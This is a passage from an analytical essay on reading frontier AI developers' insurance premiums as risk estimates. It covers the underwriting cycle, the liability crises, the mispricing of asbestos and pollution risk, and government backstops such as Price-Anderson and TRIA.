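The cycle also has cheap years, and in the 1970s and early 1980s insurers sometimes bought this cover for less than its expected loss. Hindsight explains part of this, because the expected loss is calculated using disasters that happened after the contracts were signed. Even so, anyone who used those prices to estimate the risk would have underestimated it.

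### The liability crisis of 1984 to 1986

A frontier developer would be buying liability cover, and the evidence there is less favourable to the theory. American premiums for general liability insurance hardly grew in the early 1980s, then rose by more than 70 per cent in 1985 and again in 1986, according to Cummins and Danzon. Some clients saw increases of several hundred per cent, and many could not buy cover at all. Born and Viscusi (1998) note in *The Distribution of the Insurance Market Effects of Tort Liability Reforms* that motels removed the diving boards from their swimming pools. Car insurance stayed comparatively stable. In January 1987 the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the crisis had disappeared from the headlines and that insurers' operating profits had tripled in the first nine months of 1986.

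Two increases of 70 per cent nearly triple the total, and much of that rise may reflect higher risk. Insurers' reported liability losses more than tripled between 1983 and 1987, partly because they were adding to their reserves for old policies. Cummins and Danzon also calculated the markup of premiums, after expenses, over the present value of expected claims. It fell sharply between 1982 and 1984, recovered in 1985 and 1986, and ended only slightly above normal. They conclude that higher expected losses, a return to normal markups and changes in interest rates largely explain the price increases.

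Interest rates affect premiums because general liability claims take about five years to pay, on average. An insurer that earns 12 per cent a year needs 57 cents today to pay a dollar of claims in five years. If interest rates fall to 7 per cent, it needs 71 cents, so the break-even price rises by about a quarter although the risk is the same. Doherty and Garven (1995), in *Insurance Cycles*, found that insurers' prices roughly followed interest rates, but with a somewhat muted response.

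The return to normal markups could mislead an outsider just as badly. Suppose (with invented figures) that expected claims on a policy rise from $1 million to $1.5 million, while the premium after expenses goes from 0.8 to 1.2 times expected claims. The price rises from $800,000 to $1.8 million, or 125 per cent, but the risk has risen by only 50 per cent. The later price is close to reasonable, but comparing it with an earlier price that was too low exaggerates the increase in risk.

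Capacity-constraint theory does not explain this episode well. Cummins and Danzon point out that Winter's statistical results support it for cycles before 1980 but not for the 1980s, and that Gron's support it for insurance that pays claims quickly, such as fire cover, but not for general liability. Insurers also raised record amounts of new capital in 1985 and 1986, so capital can't have been as hard to raise as the theory assumes. Winter replied that his figures left out reinsurers' capital, which may have been scarcer. Slow price approval by state regulators may also cause cycles, but it probably didn't cause this one, since regulators left most commercial insurance prices fairly free.

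Cummins and Danzon cite a government survey of large corporations in which the median price of primary liability cover, which pays first, rose by 54 per cent between 1985 and 1986, while that of the excess layers above it rose by 214 per cent. These are the most worrying figures for anyone trying to price a catastrophe, because the prices that should be most informative about disasters also moved the most. Some of the rise may have been justified. If typical awards grow from $900,000 to $1.3 million, a layer that starts at $1 million goes from paying nothing to paying $300,000 each time.

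### Who cut the prices beforehand?

General liability premiums in 1983 and 1984 did not cover insurers' expenses and claims, based on later estimates of those claims. *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets* (Harrington and Danzon, 1994) tests two explanations for prices this low.

There are two possible explanations for why insurers charge too little. One is the winner's curse. If ten insurers estimate the cost of a risk and the lowest bid wins, the winner will often be the insurer that guessed too low. The other is that financially weak insurers underprice on purpose, because they collect premiums now and pay claims years later, and their owners lose little if the company fails in between. Clients may not mind, since state guaranty funds pay many of a failed insurer's claims. In either case, insurers that charge too little should grow quickly and later have to raise their estimates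 of what they owe. But if the winner's curse is the cause, these should be inexperienced insurers.

The data for 1980 to 1982 pointed to deliberate underpricing. Insurers that had passed a lot of their liabilities to reinsurers, which can hide risky growth from regulators, generally grew faster and had to raise their loss estimates more. Mutuals, whose managers have less reason to gamble, generally grew more slowly and raised their estimates less. An insurer's experience generally made no difference. Harrington and Danzon argue that sound insurers would then have cut prices to keep clients. *Crises in medical malpractice insurance* (Harrington, Danzon and Epstein, 2008) reached broadly similar conclusions about doctors' liability cover in the late 1990s.

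A law that required AI developers to buy insurance could encourage this kind of price-cutting if several insurers competed. A developer that wanted only to satisfy the law would look for the cheapest policy, and a weak insurer might offer it. The low premium would then look like evidence that the model was low-risk.

### Cyber insurance and the market in 2026

Cyber insurance went through a hard market more recently. Between 2015 and 2019, claims on stand-alone American cyber policies came to a little over 40 per cent of premiums on average. Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, then became much more active, and in 2020 the share rose to around 70 per cent. By the end of 2021, American cyber prices had more than doubled in a year, according to the broker Marsh's index. In 2022 the claims share was back near its old level, and in 2023 prices began to fall.

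Ransomware probably explains most of the increase. Claims did not fall to a much smaller share of premiums than before, as they should have if insurers had simply been exploiting a shortage. This evidence is rough, though, because insurers were also demanding better security and narrowing their cover, which lowers claims, as would a calmer year for ransomware. A shortage of cover could also have pushed prices too high for a year or so without changing the averages much.

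A hard market can occur without a shortage of capital. Marsh's index for all commercial insurance worldwide rose by 22 per cent in the last quarter of 2020 and 18 per cent in the first quarter of 2021. The Society of Actuaries' *Understanding the Current Underwriting Cycle* (2021) attributes this mainly to insurers' reduced appetite for risk. Investments had recovered quickly from the pandemic, and insurers and reinsurers had raised nearly $15 billion of new equity in 2020.

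Reinsurers have record capital in 2026. Under Winter and Gron's theory, this should keep prices down, so premiums quoted for frontier AI now would probably include a smaller charge for capital than premiums quoted after a run of disasters. The charge for AI's novelty might easily outweigh that saving. But if premiums rose in a few years, the end of the soft market would be one possible reason.

### Three years of premiums

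Suppose an insurer sells a developer $100 million of catastrophe cover each year, and any claim would use up the whole limit. The figures are again invented, and the example ignores expenses.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's estimate of the chance of a claim | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Premium ÷ expected loss | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Premium | $2 million | $5 million | $4 million |
| Chance implied if the reader ignores the markup | 2% | 5% | 4% |
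| Chance implied at a constant markup of 2.69 | 0.74% | 1.86% | 1.49% |

The risk did not change in the second year and doubled in the third, but someone judging it by premiums alone would think it had risen by 150 per cent and then fallen by a fifth.

The last row uses a long-run average. Morton Lane and Olivier Mahul estimated from about 250 catastrophe bonds that prices were 2.69 times expected loss over the long term, according to StrategicRISK's *Market-based catastrophe risk price found to be 2.69 times the expected loss*. Dividing each year's price by 2.69 brings every estimate within a factor of two of the truth, but the false rise and the false fall remain because the divisor is the same every year.

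### Correcting for the market

To remove the effect of the cycle, an outsider needs to know how expensive similar risks were in the same year. Catastrophe bonds are useful for this because they come with a modelled expected loss. If bonds sold for 2, 5 and 2 times expected loss in the three years, dividing the premiums by those multiples would give the correct figures of 1, 1 and 2 per cent. If the bond multiple reached only 4 in the second year, the outsider would get 1.25 per cent for that year, a false rise of 25 per cent instead of the 150 per cent seen without the correction.

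A general price index like Marsh's is easier to find but harder to use. It records changes in price without separating out expected losses, so a wave of ransomware and a shortage of capital both raise it. The index also has to cover the right kind of insurance. Someone who adjusted a 214 per cent rise in the price of an excess layer in 1986 for the 54 per cent rise in primary cover would have concluded that the risk had doubled (3.14 ÷ 1.54 = 2.04). The liability market can also turn when others don't, as a comparison with car insurance in the 1980s shows.

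Comparing developers with each other, as with the $8 million and $4 million premiums earlier, avoids the need for an index, because a hard market should raise both prices together. The comparison would need to account for renewal dates. With prices rising by 20 per cent a year, a developer that renewed six months after its rival would pay nearly 10 per cent more for the same risk. More seriously, a comparison can't detect a change that affects every developer. If they all released more dangerous models in the same year and every premium doubled, the ratios would stay the same, and an outsider who attributed the doubling to the market would miss the increase in risk.

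### After the first large AI loss

The first very large claim against a frontier developer would probably raise every developer's premium at once. Insurers would have less money to risk on AI, or be less willing to risk it. They would also have learned about the danger, and much of what they learned would apply to other developers, who train similar models in similar ways. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell how much of the increase came from each cause. Froot and O'Connell could try to separate the causes by looking at insurers with no business in Florida, but no frontier developer would be so clearly unaffected by a rival's catastrophe.

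The best available comparison might be the prices that the same insurers charge for other cover. If premiums for satellites and oil rigs rose along with AI premiums, lost capital would be a likely cause. If only AI premiums rose, insurers would either have raised their estimates of AI risk or become less willing to bear the same estimated risk. A rise in AI premiums alone seems more likely after a $500 million claim, because the loss is so small relative to the whole industry's capital.

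If one specialised insurer covered every developer, as Trout expects, it would have no rivals and so no reason to cut prices in good years, which would remove half of the cycle. But after a loss it could raise premiums to rebuild its capital. In a competitive market an insurer can't easily do that, because clients would leave for one with no losses to recover. Suppose the sole insurer paid out $500 million and wanted to recover it over five years from five developers. Each would pay an extra $20 million a year, raising an $8 million premium to $28 million. By the earlier method, with a markup of four, the implied chance of a catastrophe would rise from 1.4 to 4.9 per cent, even if the insurer's estimate had not changed.

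## How well have insurers priced new kinds of risk?

An outsider who corrects a premium perfectly for loading and the market cycle learns the insurer's estimate of the risk, but that estimate may be badly wrong. One of insurers' largest mistakes concerned asbestos, a fireproofing mineral whose dust causes cancer and other lung disease. Asbestos will eventually cost American insurers about $100 billion, according to AM Best's *Asbestos & Environmental Reserves Continue on a Steady Decline*.

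### Why the bill can arrive decades later

Older liability policies were generally "occurrence" policies, which pay for injuries that happen during the policy's term, however long afterwards the victim sues. A worker might breathe asbestos dust in 1960, fall ill in 1990 and win damages in 1995. The asbestos manufacturer could then claim on a policy that its insurer had priced 35 years earlier.

In *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance*, the economist Katzman (1987) explains why insurers found it hard to price injuries that develop slowly after exposure to chemicals. Nobody can say exactly when such an injury happened, so a company may claim on policies from several years and several insurers. No insurer can be sure it has paid the last claim on an old policy.

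The law also changed after insurers had sold the policies. Traditional rules barred lawsuits more than three to five years after an accident, which kept most diseases that appear long after exposure out of court. By the time Katzman wrote, more than 40 states counted the years from the victim's exposure or illness instead. In 1973 a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers strictly liable in *Borel v. Fibreboard*, so injured workers no longer had to prove that a manufacturer had been careless. Most courts also allowed a victim to collect the whole award from one of several responsible companies. If the others had gone bankrupt, the solvent company's insurer paid their shares too, even though it had never examined those companies.

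### Asbestos

Reports of lung scarring among asbestos workers appeared in the first two decades of the twentieth century, according to Spatz in *Issues in Asbestos Disease Compensation*. In April 1957, the Home Office Life Underwriters Association (1957) heard a presentation on asbestos workers' health. So some people in the insurance industry were discussing the danger 16 years before *Borel*, though life underwriters don't price liability policies and may not have told the colleagues who do.

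The litigation was much harder to foresee. By the end of 2002, about 730,000 Americans had filed claims, which had cost businesses and insurers more than $70 billion, according to RAND's *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives*. Most early claimants had worked in places with heavy asbestos dust, such as mines and shipyards. Later ones included employees of textile and food companies who had typically never handled the material. By 2002 claimants had sued at least 8,400 companies, and RAND found defendants in 75 of 83 American industries. An underwriter insuring a food company in 1960 would have had little reason to consider asbestos, even after reading all the medical research.

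Forecasters kept underestimating the cost of asbestos claims after the lawsuits had begun. AM Best raised its estimate of insurers' eventual asbestos losses from $40 billion in 1997 to $65 billion in 2001 (Insurance Journal, *A.M. Best Foresees Asbestos, Environmental Losses*, 2001), $85 billion in 2012 (Claims Journal, *A.M. Best Raises U.S. Asbestos Losses Estimate to $85B*, 2012) and $100 billion in 2016. Patients were living longer with better treatment, and lawyers kept changing their strategies, according to Carrier Management (2016).

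AM Best has kept its estimate at $100 billion since then. Insurers held $14.5 billion in reserve for asbestos at the end of 2024 and were about $3 billion short, which implies they had already paid about $82.5 billion. That is twice the final total AM Best predicted in 1997, when courts had been hearing asbestos cases for more than 20 years, though some of the difference is inflation. Asbestos losses rose by 37 per cent in 2024, and AM Best still calls the eventual total "extremely difficult" to quantify, according to Risk & Insurance's *A&E Reserves Continue Steady Decline* (2025).

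It is harder to say how far the original premiums fell short, because those premiums also covered every other kind of accident at the insured companies. In the mid-1980s some critics argued that insuring asbestos manufacturers had been profitable. Insurers had earned interest on the premiums for decades, but most of the claims were still to come.

### Pollution

Insurers had a better chance of pricing pollution accurately, because they knew what the risk was. Several large oil spills in the 1960s drew attention to long-term pollution damage, and after 1971 insurers excluded gradual pollution from their general liability policies. By 1973 insurers in London had designed a separate policy for gradual pollution, with its own premium.

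Congress then created demand for insurance against gradual pollution. A 1976 law required companies that treat, store or dispose of hazardous chemicals to show that they could pay for such pollution, up to $3 million per incident and $6 million a year. Companies without the finances to cover this themselves had to buy insurance. The 1980 Superfund law, on cleaning up waste sites, was meant to extend the requirement to companies that generate the waste. By 1983 at least a dozen insurers sold pollution cover, and more than 40 had joined a pool to reinsure it.

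The market collapsed a year later. London reinsurers withdrew, and by the end of 1984 about eight pollution insurers remained worldwide. Most of them covered small sites such as petrol stations and dry cleaners, and only two would insure a chemical plant. Congress had to postpone the insurance requirement twice.

Premiums had been much too low. According to Katzman, premiums for 1983 were about a third of what insurers expected to pay in total claims. That forecast dates from 1985, when the industry was badly frightened, so the true shortfall may have been smaller. Katzman also blames falling interest rates and costly accidents to satellites and oil rigs, which used up reinsurers' money. But he thinks insurers seriously underestimated how broadly courts would interpret their policies. Judges increasingly treated gradual leaks as "sudden" if the company had not expected them, so insurers had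 to pay under general liability policies for pollution they believed they had excluded in the 1970s. Insurers rewrote the exclusion in 1986.

Underwriters also knew little about chemical safety and showed little interest in learning. They argued that the expertise would be expensive and that clients would hide their technical secrets. Underwriters of frontier AI could make both arguments.

Lloyd's of London lost heavily on asbestos and pollution because it had insured and reinsured many American companies. Wealthy individuals known as Names backed its policies with everything they owned. To close its accounts for a year, a group of Names paid a premium to the next year's group, which took over any claims still to come. Those premiums were far too small to cover the asbestos and pollution claims. In the early 1990s, the old claims and a run of disasters nearly destroyed the market and ruined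 some Names who had joined long after Lloyd's sold the policies. Lloyd's survived by moving its pre-1993 liabilities into a separate company.

### Terrorism and the pandemic

A single event can also show that insurers have underpriced a risk. Before September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge, as Trout describes. The attacks of 11 September cost them $32.5 billion, out of about $80 billion in total damage, and were the most expensive event in the history of insurance up to then. Because the extra charge for terrorism had been zero, Denenberg's method would have given it a probability of zero.

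Business interruption cover replaces a company's income when it can't operate. Insurers that sold it before the COVID-19 pandemic had not foreseen long lockdowns or the supply failures that followed. Some had thought about pandemics and believed their policies excluded them, but courts ruled that the wording did not.

Life insurers came through the COVID-19 pandemic fairly well. They use records of past epidemics to estimate how many extra deaths to expect, and European solvency rules require them to hold capital for a pandemic. COVID-19 may have been a mild test, because it mostly killed older people and many life policies cover only a person's working years.

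### Recognised and unrecognised risks

Trout argues that insurers competently price the risks they recognise but miss those they have never thought of. Among his examples, he counts nuclear accidents, cyber attacks and pandemic deaths as successes, and the September 2001 attacks and the pandemic's effect on business interruption cover as failures.

If he is right, that is encouraging for frontier AI, since few dangers have had more publicity than an AI catastrophe. But it is often hard to tell which group a risk belongs to until the claims arrive. Terrorism was a known risk in 2001, and Trout himself finds it curious that earlier attacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars had little effect on American insurers. Asbestos was also a recognised hazard, and some insurers had tried to exclude pandemics. In each case insurers knew about the danger but did not foresee how it would lead to huge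 claims, through a much larger attack, a change in the law or a judge's reading of an exclusion.

An underwriter of AI risk could easily make the same kind of mistake. They might consider the chance that a model helps a terrorist build a biological weapon, but not the chance that a court makes the developer pay for a year of lockdown. Most AI cover today is silent, meaning that the policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI, so many insurers charge no identifiable premium for it, just as they once charged none for terrorism.

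The insurers Trout counts as successes also had protection that asbestos insurers lacked. The nuclear pool limits what it will pay for each site, and cyber insurers keep limits small or exclude the worst scenarios. Trout acknowledges that limits and exclusions partly explain these results. His main evidence is that the business has been profitable, but that is weak evidence that insurers judged the worst events correctly. The invented $50 million policy from earlier assumed a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, the insurer's average claims would rise only from 50 to 61 per cent of premiums. In almost every year there would be no catastrophe, and its accounts would show nothing wrong.

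Pollution cover is the hardest case for Trout's view, and he doesn't discuss its collapse. Insurers had recognised the risk and priced it in a separate policy, but they still appear to have charged about a third of what they needed. An error of that size would ruin an insurer but might not matter much to someone who wants a second estimate. A developer's figure of 1 in 1,000 and a critic's 1 in 50 differ by a factor of 20, so a premium that was too low by a factor of three could still show which was closer.

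Trout points out that governments and financial markets also failed to foresee the September 2001 attacks and the long lockdowns, so insurers did no worse. That is a fair defence of insurers, but it gives no reason to expect a premium to catch risks that the developer has missed.

### Too cheap before the first disaster

In most of these cases, insurers charged too little before the first major loss, then charged far more or refused to sell. After September 2001, Chicago's O'Hare airport paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover as before. Pollution insurers went from charging a third of the necessary price to offering almost no cover within about a year. Some of the later fear was probably excessive. AM Best estimated in 2001 that pollution would eventually cost insurers $56 billion, but now estimates $46 billion.

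One reason for the low prices is the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most underestimates the risk tends to win. Suppose ten insurers bid to cover a developer, and each one's estimate of the risk is typically out by a factor of ten, with independent errors that are equally likely to be too high or too low. The lowest estimate will typically be about a thirtieth of the true figure. Even if every insurer multiplied its estimate by eleven, as the median actuary did for an ambiguous, correlated risk, the winning price would cover only about a third of the expected claims. With three bidders, the lowest estimate would typically be about a seventh of the true figure. Sensible insurers bid higher to allow for this, but a few who don't can set the price for everyone.

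Insurers may also underprice on purpose. Trout notes that in a new and competitive market they sometimes charge low premiums to win clients and collect claims data, then adjust the price later. These data are misleading if claims arrive slowly, because the first few years look profitable whatever the risk. Even in an established market, prices can keep falling while claims rise. AM Best's *U.S. Cyber Market’s Premium Grows Slightly* reports that this happened with American cyber cover in 2025.

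Insurers have continued to underestimate liability claims since asbestos. In 2025, claims under "other liability", the American reporting category that includes most general liability cover, reached 68.0 per cent of premiums. That was the highest share in 21 years and above the 40 to 60 per cent that Trout gives as a typical target. S&P Global (2026) finds the comparison with the early 2000s alarming, because in that period insurers had to add large sums to their reserves for old policies, often because of asbestos and pollution.

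Katzman gives two reasons why pollution insurers didn't respond to disasters by raising prices enough to cover the risk. Companies often want to pay less than the expected loss, even before insurers add a charge for ambiguity, and higher prices would have driven away companies that thought they were safe.

The nuclear pools are an exception to this pattern. Their prices were probably too high for most of their history and did not jump after Three Mile Island. The pools had no competitors and covered a widely feared danger. A single insurer for frontier AI would be in a similar position, so its prices might well also be too high.

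### Slow harms from AI

Some AI disasters would be obvious at once, such as an agent shutting down a power grid. Others could take years to appear. Someone might learn from a model how to make a pathogen and release the pathogen five years later, or thieves might steal a model and use it long afterwards. Software written by a model might contain a flaw, or a deliberate back door, that nobody finds until many banks depend on it. Years of conversation with chatbots might harm children in ways that doctors recognise only when those children are adults. Courts might take even longer to decide how much compensation to award for such harm. In a case of contaminated drinking water that Katzman describes, judges disagreed over whether residents should receive $8.2 million for lifelong medical checks.

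If an insurer covered slow harms on an occurrence basis, even an accurate premium could mislead an outsider. At 5 per cent interest, an insurer needs only $23 million now to pay $100 million in thirty years, so an outsider who ignored the delay would infer less than a quarter of the risk the insurer had estimated.

Insurers can avoid most of the delay by selling claims-made policies, which cover only claims that arrive during the policy's term. The pollution policies of the 1970s worked this way, and so does Testudo's AI policy. An insurer that sells one does not have to guess what courts will decide thirty years later. It can still get the price wrong, since lawsuits take time to settle, but it can discover the mistake after a year or two instead of thirty. Insurers often sell directors' and officers' cover on a claims-made basis too, and AM Best's *U.S. Director & Officers’ Liability Remains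 Profitable, But Warning Signs Are Evident* reports that the money they had set aside for 2023 and 2024 proved inadequate in 2025.

The drawback is that a claims-made premium depends heavily on the client's past work. Suppose each year of a developer's work carries a 1 per cent chance of a hidden fault that injures people that year and leads to a $100 million claim. The claim is equally likely to arrive in that year or any of the next nine. The table shows the insurer's expected loss, ignoring interest.

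| | Claims-made policy | Occurrence policy |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's first year | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Tenth year | $1 million | $1 million |
| Eleventh year, if that year's work is three times as dangerous | $1.2 million | $3 million |

Someone reading the claims-made premiums would think the risk had risen tenfold in the first ten years, although it had not changed. In the eleventh year, when the risk of the developer's current work tripled, the premium would rise by only a fifth. New developers would also look safer than old ones because they have no past work for anyone to sue over, as Katzman pointed out about chemical companies. If the policy excludes harm from anything the developer did before a retroactive date, the premium leaves out the risk from its older models.

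A client with claims-made cover must also keep renewing it. If an insurer learns that a model released three years ago is dangerous, it can refuse to renew before the lawsuits begin, leaving the developer without cover for them. Katzman suggested contracts of more than ten years, which would make a claims-made policy work much like an occurrence policy and tie its price to the client's present conduct again. But by the summer of 1986, only one insurer was still willing to cover gradual pollution.

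## What does a government guarantee do to the price?

When insurers withdraw from a risk, as they did from gradual pollution in the 1980s, a government can take on some of the losses. That may bring insurers back and create premiums where there were none. But insurers then have no reason to price the losses the government has taken on, which are usually the largest.

### Who pays above the private limit

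Suppose a frontier developer can buy $500 million of private cover. In any year it has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $200 million loss, a 0.5 per cent chance of a $1 billion loss and a 0.1 per cent chance of a $20 billion loss. (These figures are invented.) The expected harm is:

$200,000,000 × 0.01 + $1,000,000,000 × 0.005 + $20,000,000,000 × 0.001 = $27,000,000

The private insurer never pays more than $500 million, so its expected loss is $5 million a year. The other $22 million comes from the parts of the two larger losses that exceed its limit.

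A government could cap the developer's liability at $500 million and leave victims to bear any losses above that. It could instead promise to pay those losses and charge nothing, or sell the developer cover for them at a fee that depends on the risk. The table shows what the developer would pay for losses above $500 million, assuming the fee equals the expected loss.

| | Who bears losses above $500 million | Yearly charge | Yearly charge if the worst loss is $200 billion |
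|---|---|---|---|
| Liability cap | Victims | None | None |
| Free public cover | Taxpayers | None | None |
| Public cover at a risk-based fee | Taxpayers, who collect the fee | $22 million | $202 million |

A cap and a free guarantee treat victims very differently but affect prices the same way. In both cases, nobody pays a premium to cover the largest losses, so an outsider can't learn anything about those losses from what the developer pays. The private premium is the same in all three rows and both columns.

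If insurers refuse to cover losses above $500 million anyway, neither device removes a price that would otherwise exist. A cap of $100 million would remove the prices of any higher layers that insurers were willing to sell.

### Price-Anderson today

American law caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at a large reactor. *Price-Anderson Act*, a 2025 briefing by the Congressional Research Service, explains how the cap works. Each site must carry the most private liability cover on sale, currently $500 million. If an accident costs the public more than that, every owner of a large reactor pays an equal share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, these charges could raise $15.0 billion. A 5 per cent surcharge would bring the total, including the private cover, to about $16.3 billion, which is the most the industry can owe for one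 accident.

Any further compensation would need a vote in Congress, and the act provides no source of money for it. Even the $16.3 billion would arrive slowly, because owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year and would take nearly seven years to pay the full charge.

The Congressional Research Service compares the cap with the Fukushima disaster of 2011, in which three reactors released radiation and, according to media reports, damage to the public passed $90 billion. The cap for a similar accident at an American site would be $47.8 billion, because the retrospective charges apply separately to each reactor. Supporters of the act reply that victims are assured of compensation up to the cap, and might wait longer for it in an ordinary lawsuit.

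Reactors below 100 megawatts still have something close to the original 1957 arrangement. Their owners buy between $4.5 million and $74 million of private cover, and the government pays for damage above that, up to a total of $560 million. The government also covers the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites, for up to $16.6 billion per accident.

The government has charged for some of this protection, but the fee did not reflect each plant's risk. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) explains that the regulator multiplied each plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. The fee was the same for a badly run plant as for a well-run plant of equal size, and an owner could lower it only by building a smaller reactor.

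Nobody knows what the protection is worth. According to Heyes's article in Regulation, the nuclear regulator concluded in 1983 that the liability limits were significant enough to count as a subsidy, but did not try to calculate its size. Heyes had tried to infer it from premiums, and his highest figure was sixty times his lowest.

### Paying for someone else's accident

The retrospective charge gives reactor owners an unusual reason to care about one another's safety. Suppose each of the 95 reactors has a 1-in-100,000 chance a year of an accident bad enough to trigger the full $158 million charge. The expected cost per reactor is:

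95 × 1/100,000 × $158,000,000 = about $150,000 a year

Only about $1,600 of this comes from the owner's own reactor. Halving that reactor's risk would save the owner about $800 a year on the charge, while halving the risk at all the others would save it about $74,000. Owners have much stronger reasons than the charge to avoid an accident of their own, since it would destroy the plant, but the charge also makes them lose money if a distant competitor is careless.

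Nuclear utilities do watch one another. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, also from 2024, Trout describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects its own plants. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout credits this monitoring to peer pressure, the fear that one accident would turn the public against every plant, and the constant threat of tougher regulation. The utilities' mutual insurer also requires its members to join the institute. The retrospective charge is probably not the main reason utilities monitor one another.

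None of this produces a price. The $150,000 in the example is an expected cost that nobody pays or records in a contract or accounts. If the true chance of an accident were 1 in 10,000, the expected cost would be $1.5 million, but the owner would still pay nothing this year. After an accident, each owner would pay a share that Congress had fixed in advance, regardless of how safe its own reactor was.

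Congress could have made the shares depend on risk. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, modelled how long a utility would wait to install safety equipment that the regulator had ordered after Three Mile Island without setting a deadline. They assumed that the equipment would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 0.03 to 0.027 per cent and would get cheaper as other utilities adopted it, so waiting saved money. With the $5 million charge then in force, the typical utility would wait 3.81 years. Raising the charge to $65 million for everyone shortened the wait to 3.58 years. A $65 million charge with a 30 per cent discount for utilities that had installed the equipment shortened it to 1.65 years.

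These results come from a model that also assumes owners can't pass the charge on to their customers. But they make sense, because an equal charge barely rewards an owner for improving its own plant. A Senate bill of the time would have let the regulator set lower charges for less hazardous reactors. Congress did not pass it in that session, and the charges are still equal.

Private premiums vary a little more between plants. In 1987 the pool could cut a plant's premium by up to 20 per cent or raise it by up to 30 per cent based on its safety record, so the worst plant paid at most 1.6 times as much as the best.

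### Terrorism insurance

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA) instead requires commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover, and in return the Treasury pays part of the claims after a large attack. Nobody has to buy the cover, according to InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026). Insurers had excluded terrorism from commercial policies after the September 2001 attacks, and building projects stopped because lenders insisted on the cover, according to Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026).

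Under the terms in force since 2020, the Treasury pays only if insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums in the lines of insurance the act covers. Above the deductible, the Treasury pays 80 per cent and the insurer 20 per cent. Once total losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither has to pay for losses above that amount.

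Suppose an insurer collects $2 billion a year in those lines and faces $1.4 billion in claims from an attack. Its deductible is $400 million, and it also pays a fifth of the remaining $1 billion. In total, the insurer pays $600 million and the Treasury pays $800 million.

Insurers pay no premium for this federal reinsurance. The Treasury recovers money after an attack through a surcharge on commercial insurance premiums. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, explain that the Treasury must recover much or all of what it spent if total insured losses stay below a threshold set by law. Like the nuclear charge, the surcharge comes after the event, so it can't serve as an advance estimate of how likely the event was. Businesses that were never likely targets also pay it.

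But TRIA distorts the price less than a cap does. The insurer still pays a fifth of every dollar above its deductible, so its expected loss rises if a $10 billion attack becomes a $20 billion attack. An outsider who knows the rule can correct for the government's share by multiplying the price of that part of the cover by five. The correction isn't exact, because the deductible applies to the insurer's total claims, and the amount one client would use up depends on which other clients the same attack hits. Above $100 billion, TRIA becomes an ordinary cap, and there is no price for the additional losses. Carpenter and colleagues cite a modelled attack on nuclear power plants in which losses exceeded $240 billion.

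Most of the evidence on the act's effects concerns the supply of insurance. Trout cites studies from 2005 and 2006 to support his claim that such programmes make insurance cheaper and persuade more companies to buy it. According to Carpenter and colleagues, the Congressional Research Service concluded in 2019 that TRIA had produced a more robust private market, and the Treasury reported much the same in 2024. As they summarise them, both reports address whether businesses can get cover and do not show that its price matches the risk. Premiums should fall when the Treasury covers most of the large losses at no charge, even if the risk of terrorism is unchanged.

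The law expires on 31 December 2027. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it to the end of 2034, according to Roundtable Weekly's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026). From 2029, the bill would also double the minimum loss for an event to count as an act of terrorism, from $5 million to $10 million. In July the bill was pending in the Senate, where members of both parties had introduced their own seven-year extension. Congress has already renewed the law four times, in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019, according to IA Magazine's *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization*.

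### Asking insurers how bad it could be

Under the act, the Treasury also describes an imaginary attack in detail each year and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider at about the same time, and service returns within a week. All but the smallest insurers have had to answer since 2017, and at least 90 per cent do. Carpenter and colleagues want the government to do the same for AI catastrophes. They estimate that the terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year.

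The scenario exercise estimates how large a loss would be, but not how likely. This could still help someone estimate risk from a premium, because severity is one of the unknowns. If insurers agreed that a particular AI disaster would cost about $3 billion, an outsider would know that it would use up a $500 million policy, and wouldn't have to guess how much of the premium was for partial losses.

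Carpenter and colleagues argue that underwriters' discipline would keep the figures realistic, because underwriters work "with money on the line". That is true of their usual work, but an insurer loses nothing by answering the Treasury's question badly, just as underwriters in surveys lost nothing if they mispriced imaginary tanks of chemicals.

### Proposals for AI

In October 2026 a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times reported that some industry officials had called for a federal liability backstop for AI. Mondaq's *AI Regulation in Insurance* describes others in government and industry who oppose shielding developers because they think exposure to lawsuits is what makes developers manage their risks. It predicts that no federal law will pass soon.

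In November, the White House's AI task force recommended easing liability to encourage disclosure, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). If developers owed less for problems they had reported, insurers would learn more about those problems but have less reason to charge for them.

Several researchers want to combine private and public cover. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes compulsory private insurance for developers, an industry pool for frequent, smaller losses and federal reinsurance for rare, very large ones. This would protect victims, but the government would cover the very large losses, where a second estimate of the risk is most needed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the research organisation GovAI, also argues that catastrophic AI cover may need a government backstop, perhaps alongside catastrophe bonds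 and a mutual owned by developers.

Copying TRIA exactly would weaken the premium even below $500 million. Suppose one specialised insurer collects $8 million from each of five developers. Its deductible would be 20 per cent of $40 million, or $8 million. If the trigger were low enough for the Treasury to pay, a $100 million claim would cost the insurer:

$8,000,000 + 0.2 × $92,000,000 = $26,400,000

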